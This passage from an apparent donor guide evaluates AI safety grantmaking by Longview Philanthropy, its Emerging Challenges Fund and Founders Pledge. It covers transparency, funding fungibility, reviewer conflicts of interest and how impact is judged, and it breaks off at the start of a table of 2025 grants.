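Longview's current description of the process suggests that every report contains predictions. In 2023, however, predictions were optional, and Townsend learned that Longview checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant. If Longview still works this way, it will learn least about its most inaccurate predictions, because grantmakers mostly renew grants that have gone well.

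### A grant for AI governance in Europe

Kindora's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a summary of Longview's US tax filings, lists a $219,000 grant to Rethink Priorities, the research organization behind the cross-cause model. The stated purpose was research and collaboration to strengthen best practices for AI governance in Europe. Longview gave two other organizations $51,000 and $18,843 for the same purpose.

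Longview said publicly that it had used its public fund for grants to civil society groups in this area because the case for the grants was easy to understand, the groups needed money urgently, and they needed a variety of funders to be credibly independent of any single interest group.

These are good reasons to pay from that fund, but they don't show that the work would reduce the risk from AI. To judge that, a donor would want to know what Longview predicted, what its experts thought, which projects ranked just below this one, and what the best argument against it was. The tax filing covers only the last step, the payment.

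The next filing includes another $403,983 for Rethink Priorities, this time for "research and related work on AI systems". Longview may have been pleased with the first grant, or the second may have gone to different people for unrelated work. An outsider could read and judge what Rethink Priorities has published on European AI policy, but couldn't tell whether it met Longview's expectations.

### The Frontier AI Fund

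Clients who don't want to choose between recommendations can give to one of Longview's private funds and let its staff decide. The main one for AI is the Frontier AI Fund, which began operating in December 2024 and is meant for donors giving more than $100,000. It had raised $8.6 million when Longview announced its service for smaller clients in 2025.

Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that by September 2025 the fund had raised $20 million and granted $11.1 million to 18 organizations. That is an average of about $617,000 per organization, nearly 15 times the LTFF's average grant. Almost $9 million remained, a reasonable reserve for a fund that wants to respond quickly to urgent requests.

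Longview describes the 18 recipients only by the kind of work they do: research, engineering, communications, advocacy and bringing people into the field. It offers the fund's first report to anyone considering a donation of more than $100,000. According to *Our Grantmaking Principles*, a 2025 version of Longview's process page, donors to its funds get a report twice a year on the grants and the reasons for them.

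Longview Philanthropy says that keeping the reports private lets it support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Confidentiality is a sound reason in some cases. A group studying how to steal an AI model, so that companies can prevent it, may not want to publicize its plans, and a policy group may not want opponents to criticize it over its funders.

High variance is a weaker reason for secrecy. Risky grants often look foolish afterwards, and secrecy spares the fund embarrassment, but these grants also most need outside criticism. Nicolae could criticize the LTFF's $100,000 grant for a video game only because EA Funds had published it. If the Frontier AI Fund made a similar mistake, its donors might read about it in a report, but outside critics would probably never hear of it.

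Some names do become public through tax filings. The table shows the eight largest grants in Longview's latest US filing, excluding one for nuclear weapons policy.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in the US government | $1,600,000 | General support |
| RAND, a policy research organization | $1,300,000 | General support |
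| MATS, the research training program the LTFF had supported early on | $1,052,000 | Expanding the program |
| Rethink Priorities | $403,983 | Research and related work on AI systems |
| Foundation for Secure AI | $400,000 | General support |
| Neuromatch | $310,000 | Training new AI safety researchers |
| University of Pennsylvania | $240,000 | Fellowship on using methods from neuroscience to assess AI systems |
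| METR, which tests what AI models can do | $173,000 | General support |

Kindora doesn't show which Longview fund made each grant, so these aren't necessarily Frontier AI Fund grants. Kindora dates this list to 2026, but it probably covers 2025. Kindora dates the previous five grants to 2025, while Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, another summary of the filings, shows five grants with the same total in 2024.

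It contains 15 grants worth $6.2 million, about an eighth of what Longview said it directed that year. Much of the rest probably went directly from clients to recipients, so it wouldn't appear in Longview's filings. A client's foundation would have to report such a gift, but its filing wouldn't show that Longview had recommended it.

Without a public list of grants, outsiders tend to judge the funds by their managers and stated aims. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum endorsed the Frontier AI Fund because they expected it to support AI safety charities that could do a lot with extra money. They did not endorse Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. They feared it would draw people into questions about the welfare of today's AI systems, which they considered much less important than decisions about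 the far future.

The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was his main goal too, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to influence it. This somewhat reassured the commenter, who had admitted not looking into the fund closely. The commenter added that they should have focused more on which grants they expected the fund to make than on how its manager chose them.

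### Who pays for the advice

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of Longview's work. In October 2024 it recommended $15,162,840 for Longview's operating costs, though its later list of grants gives the amount as $15,961,273. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support* records four earlier grants for the same purpose, together worth about $4 million, for a total of almost $20 million.

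This is a sensible use of money for a funder that wants more people to give to its causes. From Open Philanthropy's point of view, the 2024 grant would pay for itself if it led Longview's clients to give an additional $16 million to projects that Open Philanthropy considers as good as its own. Longview directed three times that amount in 2025, although some of its clients would have given to similar projects anyway.

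Clients also don't pay for advice under this arrangement, so Longview has no fees to lose by telling them something unwelcome. Its principles include a promise never to tell donors simply what it thinks they want to hear, but this doesn't address the greater danger that Longview will try to please the funder.

Coefficient Giving's money could influence Longview's advice even if nobody at Coefficient Giving interfered. Longview's staff know that Coefficient Giving pays a large part of their costs, and might hesitate to tell a client that one of its favorite grantees is overrated or that its whole approach to AI is mistaken. They might also steer clients toward projects that Coefficient Giving would like someone else to support. A client could then believe they were filling a funding gap when they were really freeing Coefficient Giving's money for other uses.

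The two organizations have funded many of the same groups, including Horizon, RAND, MATS and Rethink Priorities. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because two competent funders in a small field would often agree. They also have good reasons to talk to each other. Otherwise, both might pay for the same project, or each might wait for the other to fund it.

Talking with Coefficient Giving makes Longview less useful as a second opinion. If both funders consult the same experts and share their reasoning, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A client who sees that Coefficient Giving supports a group, and then hears Longview recommend it, may count one judgement twice.

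Longview says, in effect, that it looks for projects the largest donors won't fully fund and groups that need a wider range of donors. It said that groups working on European AI policy needed several funders to remain credibly independent. Coefficient Giving pays part of Longview's own costs, and by the same reasoning Longview would be more credibly independent if that share were smaller.

Some evidence suggests that Longview acts in good faith. Many of its senior staff have pledged to give at least 10% of their income to the kinds of projects they recommend, so they use similar judgements when giving away their own money. Longview also discussed possible conflicts of interest in one of the older grant files that Townsend read. But sincere staff could still share most of their funder's assumptions.

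The best test of Longview's independence would be how often it recommends projects that Coefficient Giving turned down, or advises clients against groups that Coefficient Giving supports. Outsiders can find some of Longview's grants, but they can't see its rejections. Even Townsend, who had access to private files, saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded. His review is also three years old and predates the Frontier AI Fund.

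Longview's website also has less information than it used to about who oversees the organization. In 2025, its *Organisational Structure* page named the board members of its British and American organizations. By November 2026 the page, now titled *Organizational Structure*, described the British organization as a subsidiary of the American one and no longer listed the members of either board. US charities have to list their directors in their tax filings, so the American names are still public, but they appear there much later.

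A client considering a gift of $1 million can ask Longview how its past predictions turned out, including those about grants it didn't renew. The client can also ask for examples of projects on which Longview disagreed with Coefficient Giving, and whether Coefficient Giving has already considered the project the client may fund. Longview may have to leave out some names, but if it can't give any examples, the client should get a second opinion from someone Coefficient Giving doesn't fund.

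## Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and its review

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) gave ordinary donors access to the grantmakers who advise Longview's wealthy clients. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave an average of about $690 each. Giving What We Can came up with the idea for the fund, asked Longview to choose the grants and wrote the fund's public reports. In 2023, it then reviewed whether donors should rely on the fund.

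### A simpler choice for newcomers

Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) introduced the Emerging Challenges Fund under its original name in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. The philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish a book on it, and they predicted that many more people would soon take an interest. The fund was meant to give these people an easy way to help.

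Townsend and his colleagues considered the LTFF an excellent choice for donors who already knew the field. They thought newcomers would prefer larger organizations whose work needed less explanation. They hoped that, at best, the fund would grow as GiveWell had, to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

EA Funds had considered starting a "Legible Longtermism Fund" of its own but didn't have the capacity. Giving What We Can chose Longview for its reputation within effective giving and because its goals suited the fund.

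295 donors gave just over $175,000 for the first grants. According to the fund's December 2022 grants report, $70,000 went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research institute that trains people in AI safety. The rest went to work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and longtermist research. The fund spread its money because even expert grantmakers didn't know which risk the next dollar would reduce most. It would concentrate on one cause if that cause proved persistently better.

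The table adds up the grants in the fund's own lists.

| Year | Total | Share for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $175,000 | 40% |
| 2023 | $732,000 | 59% |
| 2024 | $1,293,000 | at least 57% |

In 2023, about 40 cents of each dollar donated to the Emerging Challenges Fund went to work on pandemics and nuclear war, even if the donor cared only about AI.

### Two extra tests

Every project had to meet Longview's usual standards. The ECF then asked whether a wide range of donors could understand the case for the project, and whether the project would benefit from having many donors instead of one.

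When the fund launched, a project could qualify by passing either test. By 2024, Longview Philanthropy preferred projects that passed both. In its November 2025 update, Longview treated the first test as a requirement and said that grantees "often, though not always" passed the second.

A $220,000 grant in 2023 to ARC Evals, now called METR, is a good example of a grant whose rationale most donors can follow. According to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), ARC Evals wanted new AI systems tested before release to see whether they could do something catastrophic. If a system could, the group wanted its developer to have to give strong guarantees that it wouldn't.

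A clear case for a grant can still be wrong. The ECF also gave $110,000 to two Harvard professors for interpretability research, on the grounds that understanding how AI systems work is a fairly straightforward way to make them safer. Most donors can follow that argument too, but it doesn't help them judge whether the professors will find anything useful.

In 2024 the fund found a group of projects that easily passed both tests. The European Union had adopted the AI Act and was drafting a Code of Practice to help companies comply with it. The ECF gave $733,000, more than half of that year's money, to six civil society organizations invited to help draft the code. The work was urgent and easy to explain, and it needed several funders so that the groups would remain credibly independent.

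The ECF provided only some of that independence. Many people supplied the money, but Longview chose all six groups, and Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) paid much of Longview's running costs, so a skeptical official in Brussels might reasonably have counted the ECF as one more large funder.

The fund's other 2024 grants included $150,000 for the Horizon Institute and $50,000 for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. In 2025 the fund made six grants, for AI policy in the United States and Europe and for research on subjects such as how AI might make biological attacks easier.

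When the fund launched, Nuño Sempere suspected that the best projects might be too hard to explain to pass the first test. Linchuan Zhang replied that skilled grantmakers could recognize such projects and refer them to other funders, and Sempere agreed that this was a good point. Caleb Parikh, who worked at EA Funds, thought hard-to-explain projects already had good options in the LTFF and a grant program run by FTX, but that answer is weaker now that both are gone.

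### What the reviewers read

Townsend published Giving What We Can's review in November 2023. It covered Longview's other grants as well as the ECF's because the fund was new and had said that many of its grants would free up money for other funders, including Longview's clients. To estimate what a donation to the fund achieved, the reviewers had to know how well those funders spent their money and how well Longview coordinated with them.

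Giving What We Can hadn't decided at the outset whether it was reviewing Longview or only the fund. Townsend acknowledged that it was slow to settle this, which he called a mistake. The reviewers eventually saw three kinds of private material:

- For several ECF grants, they read almost the whole internal case. For the others, they read what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of the considerations.
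- They saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, with follow-up documents for several of them.
- They also read Longview's internal guide to making grants, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its expert contacts.

The size of Longview's network and how actively Longview used it surprised the reviewers. They saw a list of projects that Longview had helped develop, including a new organization whose creation it had been closely involved in funding.

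### Two grants in detail

Townsend described two grants at length without naming the recipients. The first came from the ECF and went to a project that another funder had referred to Longview. There seemed to be good but confidential reasons for the ECF to fund it.

Longview consulted the previous funder and two independent advisors, who Townsend thought were among the most qualified people to ask. It also collected references, considered what would happen without the money, and made funding depend on the project's performance in its first year.

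The reviewers looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones. Because the subject was technical, however, they had to rely on Longview and its advisors for most of the key premises and could not tell whether those premises were true.

The second grant was several years old and came from outside the ECF. The reviewers knew the recipient, so they could judge more for themselves. Several funders had wanted to support the recipient, and each had a reason to hold back and hope the others would pay. Longview had used a calculation designed to avoid this problem, but had redacted the details in the copy the reviewers saw.

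Longview had examined the recipient's own impact evaluation and considered why the recipient might fail to repeat its past success. The file had nothing negative about the track records of the people involved, which Townsend took as a sign that it wasn't entirely even-handed.

The file also contained concrete forecasts of the recipient's performance. Longview had not fully checked these forecasts in its two follow-up documents, so the reviewers checked them against public information. The recipient had done as well as Longview predicted, or better.

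This was the review's best evidence that Longview could predict results, but it came from a single grant, which the fund itself didn't make. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts were hard to meet. If a training program already has 30 students, a forecast that at least 20 will finish is fairly safe. A recipient could also meet every target without making a catastrophe less likely.

### Uneven files and one-sided reports

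Other investigations were less thorough. At least one file barely discussed how large the grant should be, and only some included forecasts. The amount of written reasoning varied widely, though Townsend couldn't tell whether Longview had done less work on some grants or only shared less of it. Larger grants generally had more written reasoning, which is a sensible use of staff time.

More seriously, the public reports left out the case against the grants, even though Longview had considered it in almost every internal file that the reviewers could read. In the August 2023 report, Longview cited excellent references, a strong plan and impressive track records, and gave donors no reason to doubt any of the five projects.

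Giving What We Can had written these reports, and Townsend accepted most of the blame on its behalf. He thought the LTFF told donors less but was more even-handed.

Longview took over the reports in November 2023, and Townsend encouraged it to be more balanced. Its one-line summaries of the 2023 grants, published in 2024, don't mention any disappointments. In one, Longview credits a $100,000 grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mainly for a workshop, with having "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". A donor would need much more detail to judge how much credit the workshop deserved.

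One commenter on the announcement of the 2023 results pointed out that the ECF published only a few paragraphs about each grant. The commenter suggested that Longview could perhaps share more without much extra work if its process was as solid as the reviewers said.

Longview had no fixed funding bar, and it persuaded Townsend that it made too few grants to need one. The argument is strong for the ECF, which made only eight grants in 2023. But even if Longview can rank projects without a bar, it needs some standard to decide whether to fund the best one or save the money when all of them are weak. Unless Longview states that standard, donors can't tell whether it has changed.

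### When someone else would have paid

The launch announcement warned donors that large funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organizations. Suppose a group that tests AI models needs $1 million, and a large funder will cover whatever other donors don't. If the ECF gives $200,000, the large funder gives $800,000 instead of $1 million. The group gets $1 million either way. A donor who gave $1,000 to the ECF has in effect paid for $1,000 of whatever the large funder supports next.

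Usually nobody knows exactly what the large funder would have done. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it would have funded the group anyway, and the donor values the group's work at 10 points per $1,000. A $1,000 donation then has a 30% chance of adding 10 points and a 70% chance of adding whatever the large funder's next choice is worth to the donor. The table shows the result for three donors, using invented numbers.

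| Donor's opinion of the large funder's next choice | Value of that choice per $1,000 | Expected value of giving $1,000 to the ECF |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the testing group | 8 | 8.6 |
| Of little value, because it serves another cause | 2 | 4.4 |
| Slightly harmful | −2 | 1.6 |

Each donor could instead support a small project, worth 6 points per $1,000, that nobody else would fund. The first donor should still choose the ECF, even though the money will probably replace someone else's. The other two should choose the small project. With these numbers, the ECF is better only if the large funder's next choice is worth more than about 4.3 points.

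Fungibility is therefore acceptable to donors who share the large funder's values and trust its judgement. On its page about Longview Philanthropy's fund, Giving What We Can suggested that donors look through Open Philanthropy's grants to find out whether this was true of them. Doing the same for Longview was harder because many of its recommendations weren't public.

Donors also need to know whether the money their donation frees up will stay in the same cause. The commenter who wanted longer ECF reports worried about this with The Humane League, an animal charity that received $8.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Only about 10% of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to animal welfare, so a donation that displaced its money might mostly end up helping people. After hearing from the head of its farm animal program, the commenter concluded that donors needn't worry much. That would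 make sense if a funder set a separate budget for each cause, since the freed money would then stay in that cause.

The launch announcement also argued that more money would let funders support good projects they were turning down. As an example, it cited FTX's Future Fund, which accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round, though a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the rejected projects were good.

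Sometimes a donation helps even if the recipient's total budget stays the same. If the European groups are more credible with several funders, replacing some of a large funder's money with small donations makes them more effective. Other organizations have funding gaps that large funders won't fill. In 2023 the ECF gave $80,000 toward the salary of a research administrator at the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, whose government and foundation grants mostly covered only research.

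The ECF's two tests affect fungibility in opposite ways. Projects that ordinary donors can understand are also easy to explain to other funders, so they are more likely to get funding elsewhere. But the ECF gives projects that benefit from having many donors something a single large funder can't provide.

By 2024 Longview said it was looking for gaps that other donors couldn't or wouldn't fill. Its grant lists are consistent with that. In 2023, about 62% of the ECF's money went to projects also funded by Longview's nuclear weapons fund or its partners. In 2024 the only such project was the $50,000 series of talks between American and Chinese experts. But these figures leave out funders that Longview doesn't advise, so they can't show how many of the grants would have happened anyway.

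The reviewers had little direct evidence of how Longview coordinated with other funders. They saw references to Longview agreeing on grant sizes and exchanging reasoning with another funder, and they were confident that it coordinated thoughtfully. But they hadn't checked any detailed examples.

### Why the two funds got equal shares

The table compares the ECF with the LTFF. The average grants come from the funds' own figures, and the rest from Townsend's review.

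| | ECF | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grants related to AI | Smaller | Larger |
| Usual recipients | Larger organizations | Individuals and newer or smaller projects |
| Average grant | About $92,000 in 2023 | About $35,000 in the year to March 2023 |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Likely effect of a donation | More likely to displace another funder's money | More likely to fund something that would otherwise go unfunded |
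| Grantmaking process | Less room for improvement | More room for improvement |

The ECF had the better process, but the LTFF's grants were more likely to fund projects that wouldn't otherwise have happened. To weigh these advantages, the reviewers needed to estimate how much careful investigation improves a grant and how good the projects were that other funders supported instead when one of these funds got to a grant first, but they didn't think they could justify an answer.

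When the ECF launched, Townsend leaned toward the LTFF, suspecting that some of its smaller grants might be more cost-effective than a typical ECF grant. After reviewing both funds, he no longer held that view, but he didn't conclude that the ECF was better.

Giving What We Can therefore split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two funds. Both could already grant millions of dollars a year, so Giving What We Can didn't expect its donations to use up either fund's good grant opportunities.

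Splitting money between two funds that look equally good doesn't increase the expected benefit, but it avoids the risk of giving everything to the worse one. The potential loss is fairly small. If one fund was in fact twice as good, an even split achieved 75% of what the better fund would have achieved with all the money. That is a reasonable result for a ten-day review, but it would have been worth spending more time to look for the other 25%, especially since donors outside the Risks and Resilience Fund also relied on the recommendations.

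### The reviewer's conflicts of interest

Giving What We Can was judging a fund that it had proposed and promoted, run by a grantmaker that it had chosen. Townsend had helped write the launch announcement and answered donors' questions about the fund.

Partway through the review, Giving What We Can stopped managing the fund's communications, and Longview took full ownership. This gave the reviewers less of a stake in the fund's future, but they were still assessing their own organization's idea.

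One reason for recommending the ECF was that it suited the Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can had designed both as default choices for a wide range of donors, so the match isn't surprising. Townsend pointed out this conflict but still counted the match in the ECF's favor. The match was a good practical reason to use the ECF, but not evidence that its grants were effective.

Longview, like Giving What We Can and EA Funds, was part of the legal entity Effective Ventures, so this tie gave the reviewers no obvious reason to prefer one of the two funds. But they shared a legal entity with both funds they approved, while the main alternative they hadn't reviewed belonged to Founders Pledge, which was separate from Effective Ventures.

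This conflict was already due to end. EV UK (2023), the British charity in Effective Ventures, reported that its trustees had decided that November to make all its projects independent organizations. They expected this to take one to two years.

Three outsiders commented on a draft of the review: Matt Lerner and Tom Barnes of Founders Pledge, and Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving. Lerner and Barnes worked for a competitor of the ECF, which gave them a reason to look for faults. They also had a reason to stay on good terms with Giving What We Can, because it hoped to review their fund the following year. The review includes thanks to all three but not their opinions of its conclusions, so readers can't tell how critical they were.

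Giving What We Can disclosed these conflicts clearly, and its criticism of its own reports suggests that it was trying to be fair. A later review by someone without the same ties would have been more convincing, but nobody published one. The ECF had granted about $900,000 by the end of 2023, so roughly three-quarters of the money it eventually granted, including the $733,000 for the European groups, went out after the only review.

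### The end of the fund

Longview closed the ECF in 2026, after more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. Longview wanted to concentrate on major donors, and said that running a public fund for several causes takes sustained time and attention. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by September 30 went into a final round of grants.

The ECF was still small by Longview's standards, although it had grown from 598 donors in its first year to 2,171 in 2025. Those donors gave $1.5 million, less than two clients would give at Longview's usual minimum of $1 million a year each. The fund also needed public reports and projects that most donors could understand. The decision therefore makes sense from Longview's perspective, and the announcement doesn't suggest that the fund had run out of good projects.

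Small donors lost more than large ones, because Longview's private AI fund is meant for people giving over $100,000. Longview directed smaller donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it hadn't evaluated that fund in depth and that the fund had previously donated to the ECF.

Longview also said it planned to publish a final grant report by the end of 2026. On November 21 the ECF's page still listed the report as planned, so donors to the last round didn't yet have a public account of where their money had gone.

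## Founders Pledge's recommendations and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge, like Longview, advises wealthy people for free. But it publishes the names of AI safety charities it recommends, and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund accepts donations from anyone. Donors who give too little to qualify for Longview's private funds can still use Founders Pledge's research.

### Pledges and donations

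Founders Pledge's members are entrepreneurs and investors. According to *Why join*, they promise to donate part of what they make when they sell their shares, or part of their current wealth. A founder whose company fails owes nothing, and others won't have much to give for years. This helps explain why members have pledged $13.6 billion but moved only about $2 billion to charity.

The research team had little influence on much of that $2 billion. By March 2026, members and the public had given about $493 million to the team's recommendations, according to Founders Pledge's *Funding high-impact global change* (2026). That was equal to less than 30% of the $1.7 billion members had moved by then. The share is rising, and a little over half of the $359 million that members gave in 2025 went to Founders Pledge's recommendations. Founders Pledge advised 254 members and their families that year.

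Founders Pledge's program for catastrophic risks received $10.8 million in 2025, according to its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. This was almost four times as much as the year before but equal to only about 3% of members' giving. In the same source, the investor and donor Erik Byrenius describes how Founders Pledge's advice changed his mind. He used to support charities with proven short-term results, and now gives the way he invests, through a portfolio of bold bets.

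### How the researchers choose charities

The researchers first choose a problem, then the most promising solutions, and only then look for charities. They score each charity on its track record, team, room for more funding, future projects, evidence of cost-effectiveness, and any concerns, such as about transparency. Usually three to ten make the shortlist. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* says the team spends about 20 days on each charity it eventually recommends, twice as long as Giving What We Can spent on the whole LTFF.

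Policy work is the hardest to assess. A new law usually has many supporters, so the researchers interview people who were involved and try to work out what would have happened without the charity. They assume that most successful campaigns speed up policies that would have passed eventually. If a campaign gets a testing law passed in 2026 that would otherwise have passed in 2028, it deserves credit for two years of testing, or less if other groups helped.

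Success in policy depends partly on political openings that may not recur. Founders Pledge's researchers therefore treat a good record mainly as a sign of competence, and look closely at how a charity chooses its next project.

### From a diagnosis to four charities

Tom Barnes, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, wrote its 140-page report on advanced AI in 2024. He had spent part of that year advising the British government on AI policy and concluded that governments weren't prepared. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* summarizes his argument. Companies will probably build highly capable, general AI within a couple of decades, perhaps within a few years. It could cause a catastrophe, but competition gives companies too little reason to be careful. Governments lack the staff and expertise to restrain them, and the industry may capture its own regulators.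 Donors should therefore fund work that neither companies nor governments are doing.

Barnes prioritized four kinds of work. The table shows the charity Founders Pledge matched with each and when it first listed the recommendation.

| Priority | Charity | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Global resilience, in case prevention fails | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | August 2023 |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) | May 2024 |
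| Coordination between major players | Effective Institutions Project (EIP) | February 2024 |
| Technical safety research | FAR AI | February 2024 |

All four dates, which come from Founders Pledge's *Research database*, are earlier than the report's. The researchers may have been developing the priorities while they evaluated the charities, so a donor can't assume that they settled the priorities first and then searched for the best charity under each.

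Some of the matches are also loose. The report's examples of resilience work include contingency plans for dangerous AI systems and reliable ways to shut them down, but CLTR mostly advises the British government, which fits government capacity at least as well. EIP tries to bring together AI companies, researchers, funders and public institutions, but FAR AI, the technical charity, had organized talks between Western and Chinese scientists, which is closer to coordination between major powers.

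When Founders Pledge posted the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter disputed its diagnosis. The commenter argued that if AI could kill everyone, it would kill its developers too, so developers who understood the danger would have no clear reason to race. The commenter thought the real problem was that nobody could predict the effects of using AI widely for decades. Regulation or a tax might restrain companies that knowingly impose risks on others, but the commenter thought this lack of knowledge called for more research.

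Sharing the danger doesn't remove the incentive to race, though. A founder might accept a 1% chance of dying for a fortune, while eight billion other people would face the same chance without the fortune. The four priorities make sense under either diagnosis, but a donor who agrees with the commenter should put more money into research and less into regulation.

The commenter also rejected the report's claim that people have to align a powerful AI system with human goals on the first try. They expected developers to make many attempts with weaker systems and learn from the failures. If so, finding faults in today's models is especially valuable, which strengthens the case for a group like FAR AI.

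### What donors learn about the recommendations

Founders Pledge recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, because it considered British policy unusually influential. Leading AI companies had offices in London, other countries might copy British rules, and the government was about to host a summit on AI safety. Founders Pledge's paper *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* credits CLTR with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, a new biosecurity strategy and a change in the national risk assessment, which now looks five years ahead instead of two. CLTR had nine staff and wanted 15 by 2025.

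These are specific achievements, and a donor can look up the policies. But the list doesn't show how much CLTR contributed to each, or what officials would have done without it. Founders Pledge's method requires its researchers to investigate this, so they may well have an answer they haven't published.

CLTR also has a much larger supporter, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records a grant of £4 million over three years, plus an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. A donation brings in an equal amount from Open Philanthropy only if CLTR would otherwise have raised less than the full £3 million. If CLTR would have reached that limit anyway, another £1 million from donors adds only £1 million to its budget, rather than £2 million.

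Founders Pledge bases its case for FAR AI on a market failure in which companies invest less in safety, which benefits everyone, than in abilities they can sell. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* says the group's past work includes finding weaknesses in Go-playing programs that normally beat any human, and testing GPT-4 for flaws. Founders Pledge also believed that the group had influenced research at major AI companies. It expected FAR AI to spend additional funding on research, workshops and international talks, but didn't say how much the group needed.

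That may have been a small concern in early 2024, but FAR.AI, as it now writes its name, has since raised a lot of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made during 2025 by funders including Coefficient Giving, as well as plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. An extra $10,000 for general support would now be a tiny addition, so a donor should ask what it would pay for that the $30 million won't.

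Founders Pledge published less specific evidence for the other two charities. According to Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)*, people trained by LawAI have taken influential jobs, and LawAI could use "considerable additional funding" to hire operations staff, researchers and policy advisors. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* mentions a workshop the charity helped run for funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024.

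EIP also recommends AI projects to donors, so one donor advisor is recommending another here. The indirect effect could be large. If the workshop led funders to move $1 million from useless projects to good ones, it did as much good as a $1 million donation to the good ones. Someone would have to ask the funders what they changed to find out whether this happened.

None of the four recommendation pages includes a cost-effectiveness estimate or any doubts about the charity, though some seem obvious. FAR.AI's research might speed up the race that Barnes worried about, because making AI systems more reliable can also make them easier to sell. CLTR's results depended on a sympathetic government, and by 2026 Founders Pledge itself was warning that political support for Britain's AI safety work had weakened. Longview gives its clients the best case against each grant, and Founders Pledge could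 easily publish a similar paragraph for each charity.

### Whether the recommendations still stand

Founders Pledge still marked all four as active recommendations in 2025. It has since given CLTR and FAR.AI new grants, which is good evidence that it still thinks well of them. The evidence for LawAI and EIP is weaker. Their pages were still online in 2026, but EIP's included a request for money to expand its work "in 2025 and beyond", so it may be out of date.

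A newer list, Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, includes CLTR among charities supported since 2016. It gives the date of each charity's first grant, but not whether Founders Pledge would recommend another donation today. Adding a "last reviewed" date would help donors avoid relying on an outdated evaluation, as they did with StrongMinds.

### Comparing work that nobody can measure

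Where measurement is impossible, Founders Pledge uses what it calls impact multipliers, which are features that should make a donation do more good even if nobody can calculate how much. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* calls them "quasi-quantitative heuristics". The organization's climate team did much of the early work on them, and its catastrophic risks researchers adopted the approach.

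In Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Christian Ruhl, who later managed the catastrophic risks fund, argued that a nuclear war twice as large could be much more than twice as bad, because the largest wars might destroy civilization. He therefore advised donors to try to prevent the worst wars, focus on the great powers, look for neglected strategies, and pay for advocacy that influences government budgets. He also advised them to diversify, because they might be wrong about any of this.

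Ruhl's guide has many numbers, mostly about the danger. It cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is about 1% a year, with a range from 0.1% to 10%, but it doesn't claim to show how much a particular grant would reduce that chance. Founders Pledge tries to build a rough model for every charity it recommends, but it hasn't published one for any of the four in its AI report. Its global health fund, by contrast, relied on explicit estimates.

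Advocacy is a good test of the method because its multiplier is easy to calculate once someone has guessed the campaign's effect. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on an institute that tests AI models, and a $100,000 campaign raises the chance that the institute survives another year by one percentage point. The campaign preserves $1 million of public spending in expectation, ten times its cost. If the government's dollars do half as much good as the donor's would elsewhere, the multiplier falls to five.

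If the campaign raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the multiplier is one half, and the donor should have spent the $100,000 elsewhere. Both guesses about the campaign's effect are reasonable, and nobody could tell afterwards which was right, because they would see only whether the institute survived or closed. The heuristic correctly directs attention to government budgets, but it can't show that a particular campaign is worth funding.

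Neglectedness has a similar weakness, since funders sometimes neglect an area because it rarely produces results. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. Suppose the true figure is $2 million and another area receives $100 million. If doubling the money in either area would reduce risk by the same amount, the next $1 million would do about 40 times as much good in diplomacy. But if doubling the diplomacy budget would do only a fiftieth as much good as doubling the other area's, the next $1 million would do more good in the other area.

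Founders Pledge's experience with mental health is a warning against judging cost-effectiveness by neglect alone. The organization once noted that mental illness causes twice as much harm as HIV but receives a fiftieth as much aid, which suggests a hundredfold advantage for giving to mental health. But its research director considered StrongMinds, a mental health charity, less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities, which mostly fight better-funded diseases.

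The method works best when differences are very large and supported by some evidence. Founders Pledge puts the chance that a civilization-threatening asteroid or comet hits Earth this century at about one in a million, at least 1,000 times lower than the risk from climate change or engineered pandemics. That gap is enough to make asteroids a low priority without modeling any charity in detail. Choosing between two AI policy groups is much harder. If a researcher multiplies three estimates and each could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27.

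### What the fund supported in 2025

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund initially focused on international stability, which its founders believed affects several of the greatest dangers. In its launch post, Founders Pledge said it wanted to appeal both to donors who care about the far future and to those who simply want to prevent millions of deaths. The fund does not deduct its running costs from donations.

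Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes ten grants, worth just under $1.7 million in total.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
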